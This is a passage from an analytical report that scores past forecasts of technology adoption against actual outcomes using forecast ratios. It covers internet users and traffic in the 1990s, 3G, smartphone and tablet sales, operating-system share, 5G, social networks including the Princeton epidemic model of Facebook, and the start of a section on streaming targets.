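Other forecasts from the mid-1990s varied greatly. Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* collects 244 statements about the internet's future from 1993 to 1995, many from The New York Times and the technology magazine Wired. It distinguishes forecasts, which rest on some kind of model, from predictions, which may rest only on imagination.

Elon University's database of these statements includes three forecasts of the number of internet users in 2000. Charles Swett, who worked on strategy at the Pentagon, wrote that about 20 million people had internet access and cited projections of 100 million by 2000. In May 1995 Alan Meckler, whose company published the magazine Internet World and ran trade shows, agreed with predictions of 700 million or more. That December, the futurist John Naisbitt said in a newspaper interview that there could be a billion.

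| Forecast | Users worldwide in 2000 | Forecast ratio | When adoption reached the forecast level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swett, about 1995 | 100 million | 0.25 | 3 years early |
| Morgan Stanley, 1996 | 152 million | 0.38 | over 2 years early |
| Meckler, 1995 | 700 million | 1.75 | about 2 years late |
| Naisbitt, 1995 | 1 billion | 2.5 | 5 years late |

The geometric mean of the four ratios is 0.8, so the forecasts were on average only slightly low, but the highest was ten times the lowest. Four forecasts are too few to establish a general tendency. Meckler's and Naisbitt's are weak evidence of what careful forecasters thought, because Meckler was speaking at a marketing seminar and Naisbitt said only that a billion was possible.

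Extending the recent growth rate would have produced very different forecasts depending on the starting estimate. According to Meeker and DePuy, the number of users had been doubling every year. Five more doublings would have turned their 9 million users into 288 million, Swett's 20 million into 640 million, and the ITU's 40 million into 1.3 billion. The ratios of forecast to actual users are 0.72, 1.6 and 3.2. Mobile phone forecasters could at least agree on the starting number of subscribers.

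### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

Companies that built networks also needed to know how much data people would send. In the late 1990s many of them believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *How important is accurate telecom forecasting?*, a post on the blog of the software company SAS, says that telecoms executives, government officials and journalists all accepted this figure.

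Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, studied how much data the internet was carrying and concluded that traffic was doubling about once a year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years. If it doubled every 100 days, it would grow about 12.5-fold in one year and almost 2,000-fold in three. A company that planned for the faster rate would therefore have expected about 250 times too much traffic after three years.

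The claim had briefly been close to the truth. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that traffic grew roughly tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, as the web reached the public, and that growth then slowed to its earlier rate. Meeker and DePuy had reported in early 1996 that traffic on NSFNet, which had until recently been the main American network, had been doubling each year.

The number of users should also have made people doubt that traffic was growing 12.5-fold a year. It grew by about 50% a year from 1997 to 2000, so the average user would have had to send and receive eight times as much data each year, or nearly 600 times as much after three years. Most people at home still used dial-up modems, whose top speed only about doubled in the late 1990s, so they would have had to spend hundreds of times as long online.

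Network builders laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and some of it was still idle about a decade later. SAS says that telecoms companies and their suppliers lost over $1 trillion in market value and that more than 500,000 jobs were lost, but it gives no source for either figure. The traffic claim can explain only part of these losses. Many companies had also borrowed heavily to build along the same routes, and better equipment let each fibre carry more data.

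### Advertising and online shopping

A revenue forecast can be right even when the forecast of users is wrong. In a later report on internet advertising, Meeker kept the forecast of 152 million users. Tech Monitor reported that the new report valued advertising in 2000 at $3.8 billion if advertisers spent $25 per user and $7.6 billion if they spent $50. Advertisers were spending about $9 per user at the time.

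American internet advertising alone came to just over $8 billion in 2000, according to industry figures, so the higher forecast was close, with a ratio of at most 0.94. That $8 billion is about $20 for each of the world's 400 million users, or a little more once advertising in other countries is included. The higher forecast came close because it underestimated the number of users and overestimated advertising spending per user. The lower forecast was nearly right about spending per user but predicted less than half of the actual total.

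Revenue can also fall while adoption rises. Between 2000 and 2002, American internet advertising revenue fell to about $6 billion, while the number of internet users worldwide grew by more than half. Extrapolating the trend up to 2000 would have predicted the number of users in 2002 much more accurately than advertising revenue.

Some of Morgan Stanley's other revenue forecasts were too low. In 1996 Meeker and DePuy expected online services and search engines to have combined revenue of $6 billion in 2000. America Online, the largest online service, alone had revenue of $6.9 billion in the year to June 2000.

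Revenue forecasts in the videotex era were far too high. In October 1983, as Viewtron was about to open, The Washington Post cited a study by the consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton that predicted electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s, according to Poynter. Amazon opened in 1995 and sold only about $16 million of goods in 1996. Total American online retail sales in 1995 were probably below $1 billion, which would make the forecast more than 50 times too high.

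American online retail sales, excluding travel, were under $30 billion in 2000 and passed $50 billion in 2003, according to the Census Bureau, so Booz Allen's forecast was about eight years too early. The Institute for the Future was almost exactly right about the share of households that would be online in 2000, but those households were spending less than Booz Allen had expected for 1995.

### Home broadband

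Carey's 1991 paper also collects early forecasts of when homes would get broadband, a connection much faster than a dial-up modem. Optimists expected new broadband services to reach some households by the mid-1990s. That forecast is too vague to score, because a small trial would make it true. Others, writing in 1988, argued that the telephone companies' planned broadband network and fibre-optic cable would not reach a significant share of homes until the first or second decade of the twenty-first century.

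The more cautious forecasters were right about the timing. The Census Bureau found broadband in 4% of American households in August 2000, 20% in October 2003 and 51% in October 2007. But as with videotex, the product differed from the one they had in mind. Most of these households used cable modems or DSL rather than fibre. Both carried data over the television cable or telephone wire already in the house, so companies did not have to run a new line to every home.

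## Mobile data, smartphones, tablets and 5G, 1999 to 2025

Forecasters underestimated for two decades how many people would have mobile phones, then overestimated how soon people would use those phones to go online. According to a trade press article that Hill reprints, the investment bank C.E. Unterberg, Towbin projected early in 2001 that the number of people using data services on their phones would grow from about 30 million in 2000 to 600 million within five years, or about 82% a year. The bank also expected the number of handheld computers in use to rise from 11 million to 150 million.

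### The wireless web and 3G networks

Most phones of the time could show only short pages of text, over second-generation (2G) networks designed mainly for calls. A two-megabyte file took more than three hours to download on these networks, according to *Rational Exuberance*, a strategy+business article from about 2003. It would take about five seconds on a full third-generation (3G) network.

The bank's projection of 600 million was almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of at least two. There were 50 million 3G subscriptions worldwide by September 2005, a twelfth of the projection, according to Wireless View's *Global 3G subscriptions hit 50 million, says UMTS Forum* (2005). That count leaves out the many people who still went online over 2G. Japan alone had around 80 million mobile internet subscribers at the end of 2005. The projection would be too low if everyone who sent text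 messages were counted, but the bank was writing about the wireless internet. The ITU's count of mobile broadband subscriptions, which covers 3G and faster networks, passed 600 million in about 2009.

The forecast for handheld computers was less accurate. Manufacturers never shipped much more than 15 million a year, so fewer than 90 million would have been in use even if every one had stayed in use.

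The UMTS Forum, an association of operators and equipment makers, had also planned for heavy use. In 1997 it recommended that regulators make 155 megahertz of spectrum available for 3G by 2005 and another 185 megahertz by 2010. At the start of 2005, Mobile Europe's *Total increases 60% in final quarter of 2004* reported 16 million subscriptions on more than 60 networks using the Forum's standard, an average of fewer than 270,000 per network.

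Governments sold much of this spectrum when expectations were highest. In Britain's auction in spring 2000, 13 companies bid for five licences, and the price rose round by round until only five bidders were left, who paid a total of £22.5 billion. Germany raised about €50 billion that August. European companies spent $105 billion on 3G licences in all, according to strategy+business.

The research firm Analysys forecast in 2004 that Western Europe would have 27 million 3G subscribers by the end of 2005 (Mobile Europe, 2004). At that number, the licences would have cost about $3,900 per subscriber. The actual number was probably lower, since in September 2005 the whole world had only 33 million subscriptions to the standard European operators used, many of them in Japan.

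Some operators may have bid high without believing the forecasts, because the licences lasted for many years and an operator without one risked losing its voice customers once its 2G network filled up. But some bidders had clearly expected far more business than they found. Two of the six winners in Germany gave up before they had built much of a network.

The strategy+business article attributed the slow start partly to small screens, charges for each download and the many customers who already had a computer at home. It said that networks fast enough for the services people wanted were at least four years away. This was a good estimate, since Apple launched its first 3G iPhone in 2008.

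By then forecasts of 3G use had become too low. Comms Business' *Booming 3G* reported that the research firm In-Stat expected subscriptions to grow from 29.1 million in 2004 to 540 million in 2010. The ITU estimated in 2010 that there were 940 million, which gives a forecast ratio of 0.57. In-Stat was extrapolating from a service people were already buying, whereas forecasters in 2001 had to guess when the service would be good enough to sell.

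### Smartphone shipments

Forecasts of smartphone sales were too low until about 2012 and then became too high.

In 2009 Gartner forecast sales of 525 million smartphones in 2012, according to IT World Canada's *Symbian, Android to lead smart phone OS race in ’12*. A year later it forecast 876 million for 2014, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Gartner predicts Symbian and Android will rule smartphones*. In June 2011 the research firm IDC forecast 982 million for 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011).

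| Forecast | Smartphones | Actual number | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, 2009 | 525 million in 2012 | 680 million | 0.77 |
| Gartner, 2010 | 876 million in 2014 | 1.2 billion | 0.7 |
| IDC, 2011 | 982 million in 2015 | 1.4 billion | 0.7 |
| Gartner, early 2013 | nearly 1 billion in 2013 | 968 million | 1.0 |
| IDC, 2016 | 1.92 billion in 2020 | 1.29 billion | 1.5 |

The totals for 2012 and 2013 come from Gartner (2014), and those for 2014 and 2015 come from Gartner (2015) and Gartner (2017). The totals depend slightly on which firm did the counting. IDC counted 722 million smartphones in 2012, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2013), 6% more than Gartner did.

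Gartner's forecast in February 2013 was nearly correct, but it was made less than a year ahead, so it is not evidence that forecasters had become more skilful. IDC's forecast of 1.92 billion for 2020, which OnMSFT reported in 2016, was a harder test. IDC had noticed growth slowing and expected only single-digit percentage increases each year, but sales hardly grew after 2016 and then fell. The pandemic reduced sales in 2020 but explains only part of the error, because sales in 2019 were also below 1.4 billion. They were still only 1.24 billion in 2024, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Mobile Statistics Report 2026* (2026).

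The number of smartphone owners kept rising during these years, but sales stopped growing because fewer buyers were new to smartphones and owners kept their phones longer. Gartner had already noted both changes in rich countries in February 2014, when it wrote that owners saw too little improvement in new models to upgrade.

### Which system would win

Forecasts of which operating system people would use were much worse. An operating system is the basic software that runs a phone's apps. In 2009, nearly half of the smartphones sold used Nokia's Symbian, and fewer than 2% used Google's Android. Gartner expected Symbian to still be well ahead in 2012.

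| System | Gartner's 2009 forecast for 2012 | Actual sales in 2012 | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbian | 196.5 million | under 47.2 million | over 4 |
| Android | 94.5 million | 451.6 million | 0.21 |
| BlackBerry | 73.0 million | 34.2 million | 2.1 |
| iPhone | 71.5 million | 130.1 million | 0.55 |
| Windows | 47.7 million | 16.9 million | 2.8 |
| All smartphones | 525 million | 680.1 million | 0.77 |

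By the last quarter of 2012, Symbian's share was down to 1.2%, TechCentral reported.

Gartner also revised its numbers quickly. The Register's *Android to overtake iPhone in 2012* (2009) reports that a preliminary version from earlier the same month put Android's share at 14.5% instead of 18%. The final version had 17 million fewer Windows phones, apparently because Microsoft's chief executive had criticised his own company's system in between. A three-year forecast that changes this much in a few weeks cannot rest on very firm evidence.

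In 2010 Gartner acknowledged that Android was rising to second place almost two years earlier than it had predicted, according to DeviceGuru's *Android expected to be no. 2 mobile OS this year*. Gartner still forecast that Symbian would narrowly lead in 2014, with 30% of sales.

In February 2011, Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Microsoft's Windows Phone. FutureFive New Zealand reported that Gartner raised its forecast for Windows Phone solely because of this alliance. In March, IDC predicted that Windows Phone would have 20.9% of the smartphone market in 2015, according to MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* (2011). In the Fortune article *IDC*, Weintraub (2011) doubted a forecast that far ahead for a market whose leading system had not existed three years earlier.

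Windows Phone's actual share in 2015 was about 2%, according to PhoneArena's *The state of the smartphone industry in 2015*, so the forecast was about ten times too high. The error may have been larger, since IDC later counted 11.1 million Windows phones that year, less than 1% of the market, according to Display Daily's *2015 was last year for double digit phone growth*. IDC's June forecast was conditional on a smooth transition at Nokia, which did not happen.

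IDC's other market share forecasts for 2015 varied in accuracy. It expected Android to have 45.4%, and the actual share was 81.3%. It correctly predicted that Symbian would almost disappear, and its forecast of 15.3% for the iPhone was close to the actual 16.1%. But IDC expected a total of 982 million smartphones, which implied about 150 million iPhones, and Apple sold 231 million.

Total sales are easier to forecast partly because errors in the forecasts for individual systems can cancel out. If someone buys an Android phone when the forecaster expected a Symbian one, the forecasts for both systems become less accurate but the total does not change. The total also depends on things that change slowly, such as how many people already have a mobile phone and how often they replace it.

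Which system wins depends much more on the decisions of a few companies. Google let any manufacturer use Android without paying for a licence, and Nokia abandoned the system that forecasters had expected to lead. Early success also brings more success, because developers write apps for the system with the most users and those apps attract more users. A forecaster can understand why a system will grow and still be badly wrong about how much. Gartner's Ken Dulaney correctly said in 2009 that Android would grow because many manufacturers could use it, while Apple was only one company.

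The analyst Horace Dediu noticed the same pattern in the United States. In *The Innovator's Stopwatch, Part 1* (2014), on his blog Asymco, he wrote that smartphone adoption had followed a predictable curve for almost a decade, but nearly all the early leaders had lost their position.

### Tablets

Apple released the iPad in April 2010. The next month IDC forecast that manufacturers would ship 46 million tablets in 2014. IDC then raised its forecasts repeatedly, and within two years they had gone from far too low to too high.

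| IDC forecast | Tablets shipped | Actual number | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2010 | 46 million in 2014 | 230 million | 0.20 |
| March 2012 | 198 million in 2016 | 175 million | 1.1 |
| June 2012 | 222 million in 2016 | 175 million | 1.3 |
| December 2012 | 283 million in 2016 | 175 million | 1.6 |
| December 2013 | 386 million in 2017 | 164 million | 2.4 |

All three 2012 forecasts were for the same year, and each revision made the forecast less accurate. IDC raised its long-range forecast as current sales exceeded its expectations, but strong early sales can also mean that a market will saturate sooner.

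Forecasts one year ahead were good. In November 2012 Gartner predicted that 1.2 billion smartphones and tablets would be sold in 2013, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2012). Actual sales were 1.16 billion. Tablet sales grew by 68% that year, to 195 million, but Gartner (2014) attributed that growth partly to first-time buyers, whose next tablet would be a replacement.

Many people kept their tablets for years, and larger phones replaced small tablets for some uses. Surveys found that about half of American adults owned a tablet in both 2016 and 2021, so adoption stayed level while annual shipments fell well below their peak.

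### When American smartphone adoption would stop

Dediu also published several forecasts of smartphone saturation in the United States. In Asymco's *When will smartphones reach saturation in the US?* (2012), he looked at how quickly earlier products had spread through American households. He concluded that smartphones would take another five to seven years to reach saturation, which he put at more than 80% of individuals.

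In October 2013 he fitted a logistic curve to survey data from the research firm comScore. After a small adjustment that December, which Asymco (2013) describes, the curve had two parameters, 93 and 22.5. They fit his published dates if the equation is:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = (t − 93)/22.5

P is the share of mobile phone users who have a smartphone, and t is the number of months since the start of 2005. The curve reaches 50% in month 93, around October 2012, and the odds P/(1 − P) multiply by about 2.7 every 22.5 months. Dediu assumed the ceiling of 100% rather than estimating it from the data.

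The curve reaches 84% in November 2015. Asymco's *When will the European Union Five reach smartphone saturation?* (2013) gives the same date for the end of the "late majority", the fourth of five groups into which marketers sort adopters. The curve reaches 90% in December 2016, the date reported in Elmer-DeWitt's *Android v. Apple* (2013).

The table compares the curve with figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). Pew surveys all adults, so dividing its smartphone figure by its mobile phone figure gives a fairer comparison.

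| Date of Pew survey | Dediu's curve | Pew, adults with a mobile phone | Pew, all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2015 | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| November 2016 | 90% | 81% | 77% |
| February 2019 | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| February 2021 | 99% | 88% | 85% |
| June 2024 | nearly 100% | 93% | 91% |

The curve did better against comScore's own data, which include teenagers. It gave about 74% for October 2014, and the actual figure was about 73%. But Comscore (2016) found that 78.6% of mobile phone users had smartphones in the three months to November 2015, about 5 percentage points below the curve.

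The forecast ratio for November 2015 is 1.07 by comScore's measure and 1.11 by Pew's adjusted one. Both are close to 1, but adoption grows slowly near its ceiling, and in Pew's surveys the share of phone owners with smartphones did not reach the forecast 84% until February 2019, more than three years late. Pew switched from telephone to web and postal surveys in 2023, which may account for some of the rise after 2021.

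Smartphone ownership among all adults stayed at 91% from 2024 to 2026, so a ceiling of 100% was probably somewhat too high. In 2026, 79% of people aged 65 and over had a smartphone, compared with 97% of those under 50.

Dediu's simpler 2012 forecast was better in this respect. Pew's figure for all adults passed 80% by February 2019, at the late end of his range of 2017 to 2019. He also predicted that Americans would then use no mobile phones except smartphones, which was too optimistic, since 15% of adults still had only a basic phone.

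He did much worse when he applied the logistic method to a single company. In December 2013 he forecast that 180 million Americans, 68% of those over 13, would be using an iPhone by early 2017 (MacDailyNews, *180 million Americans will be using an Apple iPhone by early 2017*, 2013). That was 2.1 times the 85.8 million comScore counted at the end of 2016 (MacDailyNews, *iPhone ownership hits all-time high in the United States of America*, 2017). Another firm estimated that 132 million iPhones were in use, but it extrapolated from a survey of only 500 Apple customers (MacRumors, *iPhone Ownership Reaches All-Time High in United States*, 2017).

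Part of the error came from the method. Dediu had noticed that iPhone use was growing along a curve parallel to the one for all smartphones. If both curves keep the same slope and approach 100%, they eventually meet and everyone with a smartphone has an iPhone, which would require nearly all Android users to switch.

### 5G subscriptions

Fifth-generation (5G) networks, which operators began launching widely in 2019, spread faster than the industry had forecast. In November 2017, the network equipment maker Ericsson predicted 1 billion 5G subscriptions by the end of 2023. A year later it predicted 1.5 billion by the end of 2024. In its 2017 report, the GSMA forecast 1.1 billion connections by 2025, and in its next report it forecast 1.2 billion.

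| Forecast | 5G subscriptions | Actual number | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ericsson, 2017 | 1 billion in 2023 | 1.6 billion | 0.6 |
| Ericsson, 2018 | 1.5 billion in 2024 | 2.3 billion | 0.7 |
| GSMA, 2017 | 1.1 billion in 2025 | about 3 billion | 0.4 |
| GSMA, 2018 | 1.2 billion in 2025 | about 3 billion | 0.4 |

The world reached 1 billion 5G subscriptions around the end of 2022, about a year earlier than Ericsson first forecast and more than two years earlier than the GSMA's forecasts. Both organisations had an interest in making 5G look popular, yet their forecasts were too low.

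5G could spread without many people deciding they wanted it. Someone replacing a broken phone in 2023 could easily buy one that happened to have 5G, and many operators included the service in ordinary plans. If manufacturers sell 1.2 billion smartphones a year and 60% support 5G, customers get more than 700 million 5G phones a year. The main uncertainties in 2017 were how soon manufacturers would put 5G into cheap phones and how quickly operators would build the networks. China moved fast on both and had about half of the world's 5G subscriptions at the end of 2023.

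3G also spread through new handsets, but the first 3G phones were expensive and often bulky, with short battery life. In 2003, most customers who replaced a broken phone chose a cheaper, lighter 2G model.

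## Social networks, 2006 to 2026

Joining a social network costs nothing, so forecasters can't predict its growth from falling prices, as they might with phones. People join mainly because of who else is there. Citi's *Initiating With Neutral & $35 PT* (2012), the bank's first report on Facebook, argues that members would find another network as useful only if their friends and their friends' friends moved too.

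The same effect can work in reverse once people start to leave. News Corp bought MySpace for $580 million in 2005, while it was growing rapidly. MySpace peaked in 2008 with 75.9 million monthly visits in the United States, and News Corp sold it for $35 million in 2011, according to *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (Cannarella and Spechler, 2014). A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to a social network assumes that its membership will never fall, because the curve can only rise towards its ceiling.

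### Forecasts for all networks together

The research firm eMarketer counts people who use a social network at least once a month. Its *Social Network Marketing* (2007) estimated that 37% of American adults online did so in 2007 and forecast that 49% would by 2011. The firm's estimates from early 2011, published by HispanicAd, imply that the actual share was about two-thirds, so the forecast ratio is about 0.73. The forecast came shortly before Facebook overtook MySpace in April 2008.

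Its later forecasts were closer. In 2010 it expected the number of American users to grow from 127 million that year to 164.9 million in 2014, according to HispanicAd's *Two-Thirds of Web Users to visit Soc Nets in 2014*. In February 2011 it forecast 164.2 million for 2013 and said social networks were reaching saturation, according to HispanicAd's *Days of Double-Digit Growth in Social Network Users Are Over*. In late 2012 its forecast for 2013 was still 164.2 million, according to Chief Marketer's *U.S. Digital Media Usage in 2013*.

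eMarketer (2018) put the number of American users that year at nearly 200 million. Steady growth between 2013 and 2018 would give about 171 million in 2014, a ratio of 0.96 for the forecast made in 2010. But eMarketer supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes, so they may agree partly because its method stayed the same. It was right that growth would slow, but the market was not yet full, since about 36 million more Americans joined in the next five years.

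eMarketer's *Asia-Pacific is the region with the highest number of social network users* forecast that the number of users worldwide would grow from 1.2 billion in 2011 to 1.85 billion in 2014. This forecast is hard to score because nobody counts people across all networks. Facebook alone added about 550 million monthly users in those three years, and Chinese networks were growing too, so the forecast was probably somewhat low.

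### Twitter's target of a billion users

In 2009 a hacker leaked internal documents from Twitter, a network for short public messages. Reuters reported that one of them, a financial forecast from February 2009, projected 1 billion users and $1.54 billion in revenue by the end of 2013. *Hacker Exposes Private Twitter Documents* (2009) gives the targets for earlier years.

| Year | Twitter's target | Monthly users at end of year | Forecast ratio |
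| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 100 million | 54 million | 1.9 |
| 2011 | 350 million | 117 million | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 241 million | 4.1 |

Twitter's target of 25 million users for 2009 was about right, since it had 30 million monthly users in March 2010. The company expected that number to multiply by 40 in the four years after 2009. Its revenue target for 2013 was 2.3 times the actual $665 million, a smaller error than the one for users.

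Reuters wrote that Twitter hoped to "sign up" a billion users, which could mean accounts rather than active users. One outside estimate found about 970 million accounts in April 2014, and nearly half of them had never posted a message. By that measure Twitter almost reached its target. But Twitter planned to earn money from its users, so it would have had little reason to aim for abandoned accounts.

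### eMarketer's forecasts for Twitter

eMarketer's forecasts for Twitter were first too low and then too high. In February 2011 it cut an earlier forecast and predicted that nearly 28 million American adults would use Twitter in 2013, according to HispanicAd. Twitter reported 54 million American monthly users at the end of that year. The ratio is about 0.5, although Twitter's count includes teenagers and people with several accounts.

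In May 2014 eMarketer forecast that Twitter would have 386.9 million users worldwide by 2018, according to ITPro's *Twitter will have nearly 400 million users by 2018*. Twitter counted 321 million at the end of 2018, down from 330 million a year earlier, Fortune (2019) reported. The forecast was 1.2 times Twitter's count, but this understates the error because eMarketer counted users more strictly. It used surveys to remove business and duplicate accounts, and its count for the end of 2013 was 183 million, about a quarter lower than Twitter's, according to Bizcommunity. If the same gap had remained in 2018, the comparable outcome would have been about 245 million, and the forecast would have been 1.6 times that number.

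eMarketer had expected growth to speed up in Asia, especially in India and Indonesia. It did not forecast a fall in Twitter's worldwide users until December 2022, two months after Elon Musk bought the company. eMarketer's *Twitter Will Lose More than 32 Million Users Worldwide by 2024* (2022) assumed that technical problems and offensive content would drive people away from a service with 368.4 million monthly users.

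People who wanted to leave Twitter had few places to go. Mastodon, a rival that many newspapers were covering, had just over 2 million monthly users in November 2022, while Twitter had reported 238 million daily users that June (Carpenter, 2022, *Mastodon and Hive Social are hailed as Twitter's successors*).

Twitter, which Musk renamed X, had 520 million monthly users in December 2025 and about 550 million in March 2026, according to Social Media Today's account of a filing by its owner, SpaceX. The company had claimed 600 million. These counts may not be comparable with eMarketer's, but the predicted fall either did not happen or did not last. Advertising revenue did fall, to $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, $83 million less than a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026).

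### Facebook around its flotation

Facebook went public in May 2012. Citi published its forecasts the following month, as averages of the user counts at the end of each quarter. The table compares these forecasts with the same averages from Facebook's results.

| Year | Citi's forecast of monthly users | Actual number | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 971 million | 980 million | 0.99 |
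| 2013 | 1.14 billion | 1.17 billion | 0.97 |
| 2014 | 1.28 billion | 1.33 billion | 0.96 |
| 2015 | 1.40 billion | 1.52 billion | 0.92 |

These forecasts are among the most accurate of their kind, though their ratios look better partly because the starting total was already about 900 million. The growth Citi predicted between 2011 and 2015 was about 84% of the actual growth. Citi expected growth to slow to 9% in 2015, but the actual rate was 14%.

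Citi's revenue forecast was much worse. The bank expected Facebook to take in $10.1 billion in 2015, and the actual figure was $17.93 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2016), a forecast-to-actual ratio of 0.57. Citi thought Facebook might take a long time to earn much from phone users. By the last quarter of 2015, 80% of Facebook's advertising revenue came from phones, Fortune (2016) reported.

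*Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, from October 2011, forecast Facebook's user numbers much less accurately than Citi did. Its logistic curves levelled off at 0.84 billion users in the base case, 1.11 billion with high growth and 1.82 billion with extreme growth. Facebook passed the first ceiling by the end of 2011, the second in early 2013 and the third in late 2016.

The base case depended heavily on the two most recent user counts, for July 2010 and July 2011, which showed growth slowing. The slowdown was real, and an exponential curve would have exceeded the world's population by the end of 2012. But the logistic curve was the wrong shape for Facebook's later growth. In the extreme case, Facebook would have had over 1.7 billion users by the end of 2014, when it had 1.39 billion. Its growth slowed sooner than in that case and then continued for much longer.

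### The Princeton disease model

In January 2014 Cannarella and Spechler, two mechanical engineering researchers at Princeton University, predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. They modeled joining a network as an infection and leaving it as a recovery.

The standard model of an epidemic, called SIR, divides a population of fixed size N into three groups: S people who could catch the disease, I who have it and R who have recovered. New infections depend on contact between the first two groups, while infected people recover at a constant rate. Cannarella and Spechler thought a constant rate was wrong for social networks, because people join expecting to stay and lose interest when their friends do. In their version, leaving is also contagious:

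dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

S is now the number of potential users, I is the number of users, and R is the number of people who have left or refuse to join. The first equation means that potential users join at a rate proportional to their contact with current users, and β sets how fast. The third means that users leave at a rate proportional to their contact with people who reject the network, and ν sets how fast. The second gives the change in the number of users, which is the number who join minus the number who leave.

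They used the weekly number of Google searches for each network's name from 2004 onwards. They tested the model on MySpace, whose searches had risen and fallen. Their model, which treated departures as contagious, had a sum of squared errors 75% lower than the standard model's. They then fitted the same equations to searches for "Facebook", which had declined during 2013. The best-fitting curve fell to 20% of its peak around the end of 2014. Curves that fitted almost as well, with up to 15% more squared error, reached that level between July 2014 and February 2016.

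Facebook kept growing. Its parent company, now called Meta, reported 1.59 billion monthly users at the end of 2015 and 1.86 billion a year later. A fifth of the 1.2 billion users at the time of the prediction would have been about 250 million, so the forecast ratio is about 0.18 for the end of 2014 and 0.13 for the end of 2016.

### Why the prediction failed

Cannarella and Spechler's model assumes that every network will eventually collapse, so the data could affect only when people left. R, the share of people who have left, can only increase unless it starts at exactly zero, and they acknowledged that all networks must therefore eventually decline. Once nearly everyone has joined, R follows a logistic curve that rises to 100%.

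The data also barely constrained the timing of the collapse. In the best fit, about two people in every million reject the network at the start, and the number rejecting it doubles about every 14 weeks once most people have joined. The starting share differs by a factor of almost 400,000 between the fits with the earliest and latest collapse, although both match the search data nearly as well as the best fit. Cannarella and Spechler noted that the data up to 2012 alone would have been consistent with Facebook staying the same size indefinitely.

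"Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics" (2014) adjusted the Google search data it used to forecast Facebook's decline. Searches for "Facebook" jumped by about 20% in one week of October 2012. The paper attributed the jump to a change at Google and multiplied all later figures by 0.804. The adjustment may well have been right, but the evidence for a decline came from about a year of figures reduced by a fifth.

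MySpace was a poor test of the model because it had already collapsed. The good fit to its history shows that the model can describe a collapse, but it is not evidence that Facebook was about to collapse. MySpace also lost its users while a stronger rival was growing, and the model does not include competition. A fairer test would have included networks that had stopped growing without collapsing.

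Searches were a poor measure of use because people had changed how they reached the site. They used to type "Facebook" into Google, but by 2014 most opened an app, as Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* points out. At the end of 2015, 1.44 billion of Facebook's 1.59 billion monthly users visited it on mobile devices. Cannarella and Spechler reasonably preferred searches to registered accounts, because inactive members make no searches. The count of active users that Facebook already published every quarter also left out inactive members, and it was still rising. The share of monthly users who visited daily also rose, from 58% in early 2012 to 65% at the end of 2015.

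Facebook's data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor replied to the Princeton study with a parody, reproduced in Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)*. They praised the study's "innovative use" of searches, rather than actual engagement data, to predict engagement. Applying the same method to Princeton, they projected that it would lose half its undergraduates within four years and have none by 2021. The parody also projected that the world would run out of air by 2060, according to The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014). It fairly criticized the study's data but gave no evidence that Facebook's users would stay. Facebook itself had warned investors in 2012 that users could move to another site, as Knowledge at Wharton reported.

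### One network or all of them

Forecasts for all networks together were more accurate than most forecasts for single networks. eMarketer's two American forecasts for all networks have ratios of 0.73 and 0.96, while the ratios for Twitter and Facebook range from 0.13 to 4.1. Two forecasts from one firm are weak evidence, but the total would be easier to forecast because people who switch networks do not change it, as with smartphones and their operating systems. People can also use several networks at once, so they can leave one and still count as social network users.

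Facebook in the United States was an exception. In February 2011, eMarketer forecast that 62% of American internet users would be on Facebook by 2013 (Price, 2011, *Facebook Reaches Majority of US Web Users, What About Twitter?*). eMarketer's estimate was 60% in late 2012 and still 60.6% in 2018. But almost nine in ten American social network users were already on Facebook in 2011, so forecasting its users was nearly the same as forecasting the users of all social networks.

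A network's total number of users can also stay stable while the mix of users changes greatly. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Cannarella and Spechler had cited reports of young people leaving as support for their forecast, which was partly right for that group.

### User counts up to 2026

Forecasts are now harder to check because both companies have stopped publishing their old user counts. In 2019, after its monthly users had fallen, Twitter stopped reporting that number and instead reported daily users who could see advertisements. The daily count rose from 115 million to 126 million during 2018, while monthly users fell by 9 million. Whether a forecast of growth for that year was right therefore depends on which count is used.

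According to Meta, Facebook had 2.50 billion monthly users at the end of 2019 and 3.07 billion at the end of 2023. Meta then stopped reporting Facebook separately and now counts the people who use at least one of its apps, which include Instagram and WhatsApp, on a given day. It reported 3.58 billion for December 2025 and 3.56 billion for March 2026. Meta (2026) put the number at 3.60 billion for June, 3% more than a year earlier. Someone who gives up Facebook but uses WhatsApp every day is still counted, so Facebook could lose many users without any change in the total.

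## Video and music streaming, 2010 to 2026

Streaming services send films, television programmes or music over the internet, usually for a monthly fee. Counting paying subscribers is a stricter measure of adoption than counting the active users of a free social network. Several streaming companies also published subscriber targets for future years, which outsiders can compare with later results.

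### Disney's three targets

Disney (2019) gave its first target for Disney+ seven months before the service opened that November. It expected 60 to 90 million subscribers worldwide by the end of its financial year in September 2024. An executive estimated that over a billion households had a fast enough connection, so even 90 million subscribers would have been less than a tenth of that number.

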